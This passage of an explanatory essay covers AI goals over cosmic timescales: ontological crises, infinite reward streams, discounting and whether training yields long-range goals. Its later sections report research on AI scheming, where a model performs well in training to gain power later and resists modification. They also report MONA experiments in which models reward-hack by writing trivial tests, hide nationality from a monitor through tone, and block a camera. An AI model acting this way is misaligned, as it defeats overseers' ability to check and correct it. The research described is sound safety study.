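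A careful designer couldn't include a variable that nobody knew about. Jaynes describes how someone with the special pistons could fool someone without them. The trickster starts with the two kinds of argon apart and lets them mix slowly through the pistons. Heat flows in from the surroundings, and all of it becomes work. The argon has the same temperature, pressure and energy as before, so the other observer sees entropy fall by 5.8 joules per kelvin for each mole. Total entropy hasn't fallen, because the trickster has used up the unmixed argon, which is a kind of fuel. But if the utility function rewards any recorded fall and its variables don't distinguish the two kinds of argon, the machine has succeeded. Someone who knew of a further variable could fool the trickster in the same way, and a machine better at physics than its designers would be well placed to find one.

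### When the machine learns better physics

De Blanc calls the more general problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and its utility function usually refers to things in that model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model has no atoms as basic objects, it can no longer calculate the temperature and so can't compare its options.

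The best-known version of the problem is the diamond maximiser, a hypothetical machine whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains that diamond was chosen because the amount of it seems easy to define, as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not atomic nuclei, and they build a diamond-making machine with unlimited computing power that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the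 world outside the simulation, and nobody can say what we would see it do. It would place no value on a diamond in front of it, because that diamond contains no indivisible carbon atoms.

According to Arbital, this problem will probably arise before any discovery in physics, when a learning machine finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds and its old definition of a diamond no longer matches anything in its model.

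*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) accepts that goals based on human concerns can become undefined as a machine learns more. For example, a machine told to get as many souls as possible into heaven might discover that there are no souls. But Tegmark thinks goals that refer only to physical quantities, such as entropy, are guaranteed to stay well defined however intelligent the machine becomes. That guarantee seems too strong, because De Blanc's temperature goal was already a physical one, and the entropy that Tegmark describes as rigorously definable is coarse-grained, so it still needs a list of variables. However, physicists did carry both temperature and entropy over into quantum theory, so a goal that loses its clear meaning when a theory changes can sometimes be given one again.

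### Translating the goal

De Blanc proposes to restore the goal's meaning by matching the old model to the new one. The method uses one map that gives, for each state in the new model, the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to, and a second map that does the same in reverse. It chooses the maps so that translating one model's predictions about sensor readings and the effects of actions into the other model gives results as close as possible to that model's own predictions. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to.

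De Blanc tested this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model is then replaced with one that has five positions. A simple search program matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. Only the right-hand end kept a utility of 1, as most people would expect.

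The method works for models with a short, finite list of states. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves continuous models, which physics mostly uses, for later work.

Even with a better algorithm, matching predictions wouldn't settle every choice. Once the diamond maximiser knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person, which might stay unsettled even if we knew every fact about its brain. Entropy has raised the same problem. When Asimov's story appeared in 1956, physicists assigned no entropy to black holes. Jacob Bekenstein did so in 1973, and in 1977 Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking extended the idea to the cosmological horizon. The physics of 1956 made no predictions about either,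 so a translation that includes them fits the old model as well as one that leaves them out, but the choice changes the amount of entropy to be reversed by a factor of more than 10^30.

The machine might not be able to ask its programmers what they meant, because its definition of "programmer" could fail in the same way. AC could not have asked in any case, since its programmers had been dead for trillions of years.

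### Saying what low entropy is for

The alternative is to specify what people want from reversing entropy and leave entropy itself out of the goal. Asimov's technicians wanted the Sun to keep shining and people to keep living, and they cared about entropy only because it threatened both. If the goal were "keep life going" or "keep computing", waiting for galaxies to leave or tricking an observer with argon would be worthless unless it helped achieve that goal.

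This repair changes which plans count as successful. Endless cooling, for example, would meet the goal of continuing to compute, but not the strict goal of reversing entropy. Anyone who prefers the new wording therefore treats reversing entropy as only a means to another goal.

It also brings back the problem of definition. Tegmark lists several candidate goals that he thinks could be defined exactly, including the share of all matter in the form of a particular organism, the computing capacity of the universe, and the amount of consciousness in it. None is clearly desirable. The organism could be *E. coli*. A universe with the greatest possible computing capacity might compute nothing of interest and contain no people. More consciousness isn't obviously better either, since ten billion people in unbearable pain would have more of it than nine billion happy ones. Tegmark concludes that nobody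 has yet found a final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable.

He also argues that a fully specified goal would define how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, but time may not have an end, and an arrangement reached earlier usually won't last. So a machine told to keep life going would also need a rule for comparing one endless future with another.

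## The view that an unending future cannot be summed up

Suppose a machine's goal is to keep computing, and it scores each plan by adding up the operations it would complete each year. These yearly figures form a reward stream. If every stream ends, the machine can pick the plan with the largest total. Some economists and philosophers doubt that there is any satisfactory way to compare streams that never end.

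A plan that yields 2 units of value every year forever is better each year than one that yields 1, but both totals are infinite, so the ordinary sum ranks them equal, as Ord points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025). A plan that yields nothing for a trillion years and then 1 unit a year also has an infinite total. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because a 1 per cent chance of an infinite total has the same infinite expected value as a certain one. If every action leaves some chance of an endless future, every action gets the same score, and the machine has no reason even to protect itself.

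### Discounting, averaging and overtaking

The usual fix is a constant discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 a year, the stream of 1s is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and the stream of 2s is worth 200, so the totals are finite and in the right order.

Discounting, however, gives the far future almost no weight. A reward 10^12 years away has a weight of about 10^(-4.4 × 10^9), a decimal that starts with more than four billion zeros. No physically possible reward could be large enough to make up for that. Krauss and Starkman's limit on what a civilisation could ever process is about 10^120 bits, and even a reward of 10^120 units counts for less than one unit today if it is more than about 27,500 years away. A yearly factor closer to 1 only pushes the problem further into the future. With a factor of 1 − 10^-12, a reward 10^12 years away keeps 37 per cent of its value, but one 10^14 years away keeps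 about 4 × 10^-44 of it.

Perhaps the machine should discount by the time it experiences instead of the time on an outside clock. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest this for civilisations that can pause themselves, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. A trillion-year sleep would then not reduce the weight of the years experienced after it. But if each experienced year counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the first thousand carry more than 99.99 per cent of the total weight, so the machine would gain almost nothing from having enough energy to think for longer than that.

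Another solution is to compare long-run averages. The two original streams average 1 and 2, and every year gets equal weight. But changing any finite number of years leaves the average the same. The stream (0, 1, 1, 1, …) averages 1, just like (1, 1, 1, 1, …), and so does the plan that wastes its first trillion years. Ord compares averaging to a dark filter on a camera, which makes a dazzling scene visible but hides the detail in the shadows.

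Averaging works especially badly for a machine with limited energy. If the machine can complete only finitely many operations, its average over an endless future is zero whatever it does. Even Dyson's hibernating creature, which has infinitely many thoughts but has them ever more slowly, averages zero, as it would if it had died on the first day.

Under the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion, one stream is better than another if, from some date onwards, its running total is always higher. This ranks (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 1, …), and (1, 1, 1, …) above (0, 1, 1, …), without any discounting.

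It cannot rank every pair, however. The running totals of (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, so the lead switches every year and neither stream overtakes the other for good. The ranking can also depend on the order of the rewards. The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …) each contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so each is a rearrangement of the other, but the first overtakes the second.

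Overtaking also only ranks streams, without measuring how much better one is than another. A machine would need that measure to weigh a small chance of a much better stream against a large chance of a slightly better one. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (2007) that no rule for giving each stream a number can reproduce the overtaking order. A machine that ranked futures by overtaking could not have a utility function in the ordinary sense.

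### Why no score can do everything

The failures of these methods have a common cause. Two conditions seem reasonable for any rule that gives each stream a number.

- **Pareto**: if a change makes at least one year better and no year worse, the number goes up.
- **Equal treatment**: if two years swap their rewards, the number stays the same.

Economists already knew that no continuous rule could satisfy both conditions. A rule is continuous, roughly, if tiny changes to a stream never make its score jump. Basu and Mitra (2003) proved in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* that no rule can satisfy both conditions, even if jumps are allowed.

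The reason is that there aren't enough numbers. Even if every reward is 0 or 1, mathematicians can build a family of streams, one for each point on a line, so that a stream further along has a 1 wherever an earlier stream does, plus infinitely many more. By the Pareto condition, changing a single 0 to a 1 in any stream must raise its score, which leaves a gap between the old score and the new one. A stream further along still scores higher than an earlier stream with one changed digit, because it has infinitely many extra 1s, so no two streams' gaps can overlap. The scores would therefore need a separate gap for every point on the line. But each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains, and fractions can be put in a list (1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and so on), while the points on a line are too numerous for any list, even an endless one.

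Discounting satisfies the Pareto condition, which says that improving one year without worsening any other makes the whole future better, but it gives later years less weight. Averaging over an unending future weights all years equally, but improving any single year leaves the average unchanged. The overtaking criterion satisfies Pareto and treats years equally, but it only compares futures with each other and doesn't assign each one a number.

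Economists have studied whether a rule can satisfy weaker versions of the Pareto condition. According to *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020), no rule works even if the score need only rise when infinitely many years improve. A rule can exist if the score need only rise when every year improves. For example, if all rewards are whole numbers from zero upwards, the machine could score each stream by its worst year. Swapping two years doesn't change the lowest reward, and improving every year raises it. But this rule gives (1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 2, 2, …) the same score, so a machine that had one bad year would have no reason to do better afterwards. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) is the most recent work in the search for a compromise that ignores fewer improvements.

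Ord would rather use the hyperreals, which extend the ordinary number line with infinite and infinitely small quantities. He assigns (1, 1, 1, …) the infinite value ω. Doubling every reward then gives (2, 2, 2, …) a value of 2ω, and removing the first reward gives (0, 1, 1, …) a value of ω − 1. This keeps both of Basu and Mitra's conditions, because their proof applies only to ordinary numbers.

But the value of some streams, including those in pairs where the lead keeps changing, depends on a choice that mathematicians can prove possible but cannot write down. Ord accepts that any ranking with both conditions must either leave some pairs unranked or rely on such a choice. A philosopher may be able to tolerate that, but an engineer could not program a complete ranking of all endless streams. The practical option is to leave some pairs unranked and hope that the machine never has to choose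 between them.

### Which machines keep to their plans?

A machine working over aeons also needs to avoid abandoning its own plans. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, even though nothing has changed except that the money is closer. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which ways of weighting the future lead to such reversals. They found that a machine keeps to its plans in every possible environment only if it never changes the relative weights of future dates, though it may multiply all the remaining weights by the same number as it ages.

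| Weighting | Keeps to its plans? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Constant discount factor | Yes | The far future counts for almost nothing |
| Fixed lifetime: every reward counts fully until a set date | Yes | Someone must choose the date |
| Moving horizon: only the next H steps ever count | No | Can postpone a reward forever |
| Hyperbolic: a reward d days away has weight 1/(1 + d) | No | Preferences reverse as rewards approach |
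| No discounting | Yes | The total may be infinite |

A moving horizon can make an agent postpone a reward forever. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead plans to wait one step and take 2/3. At the second step, 3/4 is only one step away, so the agent waits again. It does the same at every later step and collects nothing.

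An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per step does much better. It stops at the ninth or tenth step, which it values equally, and collects about 0.9. The short-sighted agent could also do better if it knew it was short-sighted and treated its future selves as other players in a game. If the self at step 2 expects the self at step 3 to wait, it has no better reward within its horizon, so it takes 2/3.

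An agent that does not discount the future keeps to its plans, but in this case no plan is best, because however long the agent decides to wait, waiting one more step would give a slightly better result.

If the weights must depend only on how far away a reward is, a constant discount factor is the only scheme that avoids reversals. Other schemes also avoid them if the weights are attached to fixed dates. For example, year n could have weight 1/n². These weights add up to about 1.64, so bounded rewards give a finite total. A reward in year 10^12 has a weight of 10^-24, but a large enough payoff could make up for that. The machine also becomes more patient with age, since in year n about half of the remaining weight lies beyond year 2n. But the first year has 61 per cent of all the weight only because the count starts there, and if the machine restarted the count, it might reverse its plans.

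### AIXI and the choice of horizon

Even a perfectly intelligent agent faces the question of how far ahead to look. The standard mathematical model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, starts by giving shorter programs a higher probability, and revises the probabilities as it observes the world. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could carry out the calculation, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats "Universal AI", the theory that AIXI belongs to, as the end point of machine intelligence.

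In its original form, AIXI at step k maximises the expected value of

r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_m,

where m is the last step of its life. Its designers have to supply m. Suppose AIXI can either collect 1 unit at every step or spend 1,000 steps building something that then yields 10 units at every step. If m is 1,000, building is worthless. If m is 10,000, building gives 90,000 units instead of 10,000. The better choice changes at about m = 1,111, and AIXI could predict both streams perfectly without learning what m ought to be. With a set lifetime of a trillion years, it would also care nothing for the year after that, and would use up anything that could bring it a little more reward before the deadline.

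Replacing m with a horizon that moves forward can lead to endless postponement, and a discount factor also has to be chosen somehow. Lattimore and Hutter describe a suggestion by Shane Legg and Hutter to drop explicit discounting and consider only environments whose rewards shrink enough for the total to be finite. The limit then comes from the agent's assumptions about the world rather than its preferences. This is elegant, but a machine that can consider only such worlds will act as if it lives in one even if the assumption is false.

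### A total and a target

"Maximise total computation" is a sum, so all these difficulties apply to it. AC's goal, "reverse entropy at some time", instead scores 1 if the machine achieves it and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected score of any action can't exceed 1 however long the future lasts. The goal is therefore coherent without discounting, once someone has defined entropy.

The drawback of this scoring is that the machine would be indifferent to delay, since success next year and success in 10^90 years both score 1. If it had a 90 per cent chance of reversing entropy today and a 90.0001 per cent chance in a billion years, it would wait. Such a machine would have served the technicians in Asimov's story poorly, because they wanted to keep the Sun shining.

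A target doesn't guarantee a best plan either. If the machine's chance of success were 1/2 if it acted at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, it would always have a reason to wait one more step, like Lattimore and Hutter's undiscounted agent.

### The button that nobody presses

Indifference to delay leads to a stranger problem, the procrastination paradox, which comes from work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on machines that build their own successors. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduces "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A machine that worked on one problem for trillions of years would probably have to rebuild itself many times, and it would want to be able to trust each new version.

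It is hard to prove that such trust is justified. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that accepts only proofs therefore can't trust a successor that reasons in exactly the same way. One way round this is to use an endless sequence of systems, one for each agent, in which each system can prove that whatever the next one proves is true.

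*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes what can then go wrong. Each agent in an endless line gets a turn to press a button, and scores 1 if it or any later agent presses. Every agent presses unless it can prove that a later agent will. The first agent reasons that the second will either press or have a proof that someone after it will. Since the first agent trusts the second's proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button later, so it doesn't press. The second agent reasons the same way about the third, and so on down the line, so nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has a proof that somebody will.

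Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that explains the failure. If every theory in an endless series includes ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then none of them can be true of the ordinary whole numbers. They can be true only of "nonstandard" numbers, some of which are larger than any number reachable by counting. The agents can prove that someone presses the button at some step n, but n may be one of those larger numbers, in which case no agent ever reaches that step.

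Using probabilities in place of proofs doesn't automatically help. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* rebuilds the puzzle with an idealised oracle that answers questions about the agents' probabilities. Every agent can consistently assign probability 1 to someone pressing the button, even though nobody does. Probabilities help more with trust itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem is no obstacle to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. But an agent that rightly trusts its successors can still be indifferent about which of them does the work.

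The risk of being destroyed gives the machine a reason to act sooner. Suppose each year brings a one-in-a-billion chance that something destroys the machine and all its successors. Its chance of surviving a billion years is then only 37 per cent, so it would take the 90 per cent chance today. This has the same effect as a discount factor, but the machine doesn't have to care less about the future, because the risk is already in its probabilities. It does have to believe that the risk never fades, because waiting could become attractive again if the machine became safer fast enough.

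A designer could also require that events far enough in the future make little difference to the score. Contributors to the online discussion of the button puzzle considered this and asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. Anyone who thinks it couldn't will object to building a machine that assumes it could.

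### If the future holds only finitely many operations

The main reply is that a real machine would never face an endless stream of rewards. Finite energy, a minimum temperature and unavoidable errors would limit it to finitely many operations in a universe with a cosmological constant, so every reward stream would be zero after some point.

Suppose the machine has enough energy for ten operations. It could do one a year for ten years or one every billion years, and the total would be ten either way. A plan that wastes half the energy totals five. The ordinary sum ranks these plans correctly, treats all years alike and rises whenever any year improves, so it satisfies both of Basu and Mitra's conditions. Their theorem covers every stream of rewards, including endless ones that a machine could never physically obtain.

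The minimum temperature also limits how long it pays to wait. On Sandberg and colleagues' figures, the cooling of the background radiation doubles the number of erasures a joule will buy about every 14 billion years. If the cooling never stopped, saving the energy would always be better than using it, and the machine would never compute anything. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Because the temperature levels off after about 1.4 × 10^12 years, they conclude that at some point it becomes rational to start spending. (They use this to suggest that alien civilisations might be asleep, waiting for the cold.)

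The minimum temperature isn't quite enough to guarantee a best plan, because the machine's waste heat keeps it slightly warmer than its surroundings, and it gets cooler the more slowly it works. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies. At 10^-8 kelvin, it could make its energy last about 6 × 10^44 years and perform 10^93 erasures. Close to the minimum temperature, it could perform 10^115, but would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from each one. By their formula, it would reach the minimum only if it used no power, so going slower always gains a little. But the gains shrink towards nothing, while the hardware and data slowly decay. Eventually another year's delay loses more than it gains, so there is a best plan.

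A finite future also settles the button puzzle. If there is a last agent, it knows nobody will come after it, so it presses the button. Earlier agents may still leave the job to the last one, unless they think something might go wrong before then.

The reply depends on the machine knowing an upper limit on the number of operations, not merely that the future is finite. Suppose it thinks there is a 1/n chance that the future allows at least n operations, for every n. The future is then certain to be finite, but the expected number of operations is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Ord makes the same point about time. If the yearly risk of extinction falls quickly enough, the expected length of the future can be infinite even though extinction is certain. The infinities also return if the machine gives an endless future any chance at all, and it would then have to decide how seriously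 to take that chance. A machine that wanted only to reverse entropy once would avoid the infinities in all these cases, because even an endless future can't raise its score above 1.

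## The view that ordinary training would not produce cosmic goals

Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence could go with any goal allows for a machine devoted to reversing entropy, but it doesn't establish how likely such a machine is. Sceptics argue that no step in the way engineers actually make AI systems would give a machine a goal about the far future of the universe.

### What training rewards

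Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the parameters slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training scores the system, such as one answer to a question, a game of Go or a day's work on a piece of software.

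Events after a training episode come too late to affect its score. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) considers a system trained on month-long episodes, and notes that a month is still very different from a trillion years. No training process could penalise the system for neglecting distant galaxies in the year five trillion, because nobody could observe the result in time to adjust the parameters. But it would penalise the system for giving up reward this month for the sake of those galaxies. So training never rewards a cosmic goal for its distant results, and tends to remove the goal if it gets in the way of the task.

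Engineers can be wrong about where an episode ends, however. Carlsmith distinguishes what people call an episode from the period over which training actually pushes the system to improve its results. Suppose each day is a separate episode, and an agent can either take 1 point or give 10 points to the next day's agent. One common algorithm learns to take the point. Another, called Q-learning, sometimes learns to give, even when it ignores all rewards after the current day. It averages the rewards received alongside each action. An agent that usually gives has usually received 10 points from the day before, so the algorithm wrongly credits those points to giving. Carlsmith reprints results for five Q-learning agents from an experiment with a game of this kind, in which three learned to take and two gave almost 90 per cent of the time.

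A sceptic therefore can't rely on the official length of an episode. But even if leaks like this joined every episode in a training run into one, that episode would last only as long as the run, which is far less than the lifetime of a star.

### Three different horizons

People often slide from "this system can do long tasks" to "this system cares about the distant future". Three lengths of time are easy to confuse here:

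- The training horizon is how far ahead the consequences of an action can affect the system's score.
- Task length is how long a job the system can complete.
- Goal reach is how far into the future the outcomes that matter to the system extend.

The best-known measurements are of task length. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

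That figure measures competence, not whether the model has goals for anything that happens after it hands in the work. A contractor can finish a 16-hour programming job without caring whether anyone uses the program, and a person can hope humanity will survive for a billion years without being able to program.

### How a goal could outlast its episode

Training can produce a goal that it never directly rewarded. Suppose engineers train a model on maths problems and allow five minutes for each. The model might acquire the goal "solve this problem within five minutes". It might instead acquire "solve this problem", which leads to the same behaviour as long as working on the problem now is the best way to get it solved. Carlsmith suggests that goals may have no time limit by default. Making a model indifferent to everything after a certain moment would take extra work, which engineers might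 not know how to do or want to do.

This could explain how a question becomes a lasting goal, a step that Asimov left out. A machine whose goal was to answer the technicians' question, with no deadline, might work on it for as long as it could keep running.

Even a goal with a limit may not have the limit its designers intended. A model might learn that it has 100 clicks to complete a task, or a certain number of steps in a simulation. If a user then leaves for a year between messages, the model has used none of its clicks or steps. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch between a model's time and calendar time makes goals more likely to extend past the episode.

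A goal could also expand in scope when a system tries to make sense of its own motives. A model might begin with a messy set of habits that favour collecting gold coins, then conclude that it "really wants" as many gold coins as possible over all time. Some people have moved from everyday concerns to very long-term ones by thinking about ethics, but Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about AI. Many thoughtful people stay focused on the near future, and he worries that researchers who care about the next trillion years too readily assume that any rational mind would too.

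### Is a goal without a limit simpler?

Another argument is based on simplicity. A goal without a time limit is simpler than the same goal with one, because it has one fewer condition. Gradient descent may favour simpler solutions, perhaps because a goal that takes fewer parameters to encode leaves more for doing the task.

Carlsmith accepts that goals reaching beyond the episode can probably be simpler, partly because there are so many of them to choose from, but he thinks the advantage may be very small. A capable model needs concepts such as "reward" and "honesty" whatever its goal is, so the only extra parameters are those that direct its motivation at one concept instead of another. A 50-bit label could pick out any one of 2^50 concepts, or about a million billion. At one parameter per bit, choosing the simplest goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion for a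 model with a trillion parameters. If a time limit were just one more concept to point to, leaving it out would save similarly few.

He also doubts the argument's implications. If simplicity alone determined a model's goals, training would produce whichever long-term goal was simplest. That might be "maximise hydrogen", even for a model trained only to collect gold coins. Reversing entropy is also a short goal to state, but it has little to do with the tasks on which companies train their models.

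One of Carlsmith's examples is closer to ordinary work. A model trained to do science might come to want to understand as much about the universe as it can. If that goal had no time limit, the machine would have a reason to make free energy last, and perhaps to study whether the second law of thermodynamics has exceptions. Reversing entropy would then be at most a means to that understanding.

### When a long-range goal earns a good score

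A long-range goal might also survive training because the model can predict the effects of training. Suppose a model has the goal of getting gold coins over all time and predicts that a poor score will lead to changes in its goals. It then has a reason to do whatever scores well now and pursue the coins later. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as a way of gaining power later for itself or other AIs. A schemer's distant goal no longer reduces its reward, so training does not penalise the goal as the sceptic expects.

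Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and was trained in the ordinary way on varied, long, real-world tasks. He says the number comes from his gut. Scheming also requires much less than a cosmic goal, because a schemer need only care far enough ahead for waiting to benefit it, which might be a few years.

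A stronger version of the story, in which gradient descent turns a model into a schemer because scheming scores well, gives some reason to expect cosmic goals. Carlsmith notes that goals that require vast resources, such as maximising something over all of space and time, would motivate scheming more reliably than modest ones. Training that pushed a model towards whatever goal made it scheme could therefore produce a goal on that scale.

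Gradient descent works by tiny changes, which may make it hard for training to turn short-term goals into long-term ones. Suppose a model is curious only about the current episode. Making its curiosity last slightly longer may not improve its score, because the model would still have no prospect of escaping modification within that time. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend the evening with his family. No tiny adjustment to the connections in his brain would make him devote himself to the distant future. Carlsmith considers this objection serious but not decisive, since people have also found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve by small steps.

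### Training against long-range goals

Long-range goals are easiest to remove before a model understands that it is in training. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it scores badly, and gradient descent makes such letters less likely. Engineers can also test for such goals by offering the coin-collecting model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and penalising it if it accepts. This method becomes unreliable once the model understands its situation, because a schemer would refuse the offer so that training would not change it.

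Commercial pressure favours longer-term goals. A company might want a system that maximises its profits over the next year, but it can't wait a year to score each attempt during training. It could instead have people judge whether each short piece of work is likely to help in the long run. If this works as intended, the model ends up caring about next year's profits, although its training episodes last only minutes. It might instead learn to care about pleasing the judges. Carlsmith thinks goals that outlast the episode are more likely in models that people deliberately train to pursue long-term results. Even so, the goal the company wants in this example extends only a year ahead.

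### Deliberately short-sighted training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use a similar kind of judgement to make systems safer in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the total of present and future rewards. MONA counts only the reward for the current action, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. To make up for the lost foresight, an overseer adds a reward for actions that look likely to be useful later, and must do so without waiting to see what happens.

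MONA is a training method meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings.

In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for valid, correct tests and another for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced a lower measured score but better code. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

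In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject it. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. The monitor detected almost none of this, giving penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions. The experimenters ran each method five times.

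The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, each step deducted 0.01, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent could get a second point by blocking the camera first, which raised its total score if the detour took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that optimised one step at a time didn't learn to block the camera. The further ahead the agent optimised, the more likely it was to learn this.

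These results support the sceptic's claim that engineers can control how far ahead training makes a system plan. But the protection is easy to lose. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result obtained when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The model learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned.

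MONA also controls only what reinforcement learning encourages. A model might already have a character with long-range aims, perhaps from its earlier training on text, and short-sighted rewards wouldn't necessarily remove them. The method may also make systems less capable, because they won't learn good strategies that their overseers can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced that move, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems.

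A MONA system could still contribute to a cosmic project as long as its overseers approved each step, but the distant goal would belong to the overseers, just as it belongs to the operators when they renew a machine's assignment every morning.

### How current models weigh the future

*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes an attempt to measure how much existing language models value later rewards. The models repeatedly chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers worked out which future sum the model treated as equal to $1,000 today. They then tested whether a constant discount factor or a hyperbolic curve, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly, fitted the results better.

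A hyperbolic discount curve closely matched the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and across several models the fit improved with model size. A hyperbolic curve gives the far future much more weight than a constant discount factor does. If a five-year delay halves the value of a reward, then on a hyperbolic curve the reward keeps about half a per cent of its value after a thousand years and about 5 × 10^-14 of its value after 10^14 years.

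*Utility Engineering* concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The hyperbolic shape of their discount curves doesn't establish this, since a hyperbolic curve can also be very steep. People discount hyperbolically too, so the models may be reproducing a pattern in human writing. The paper's main analysis also excluded any model whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve. An earlier study, *LLM economicus?* (2024), used delays of up to 50 years and sums of up to $1,000, and found that every model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. Neither study justifies extending a curve from decades to the lifetime of stars.

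Another experiment in *Utility Engineering* asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models gave lower ratings to reversals of their stronger preferences. This resembles the instrumental goal of keeping one's goals unchanged, but the models were only comparing descriptions. The paper says the result doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

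### Do models keep to the goals they are given?

A machine working on one problem for aeons would have to avoid distraction. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this over much shorter periods. They put four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in charge of a simulated investment fund, and told each either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, each model then faced pressure towards the opposite goal from news reports and colleagues' emails, but received no order to change.

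The drift score measured how far the share of the budget going to the right companies fell compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80 per cent to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 runs. When the goal was stated plainly, models told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling a model that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift substantially. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best, keeping almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent.

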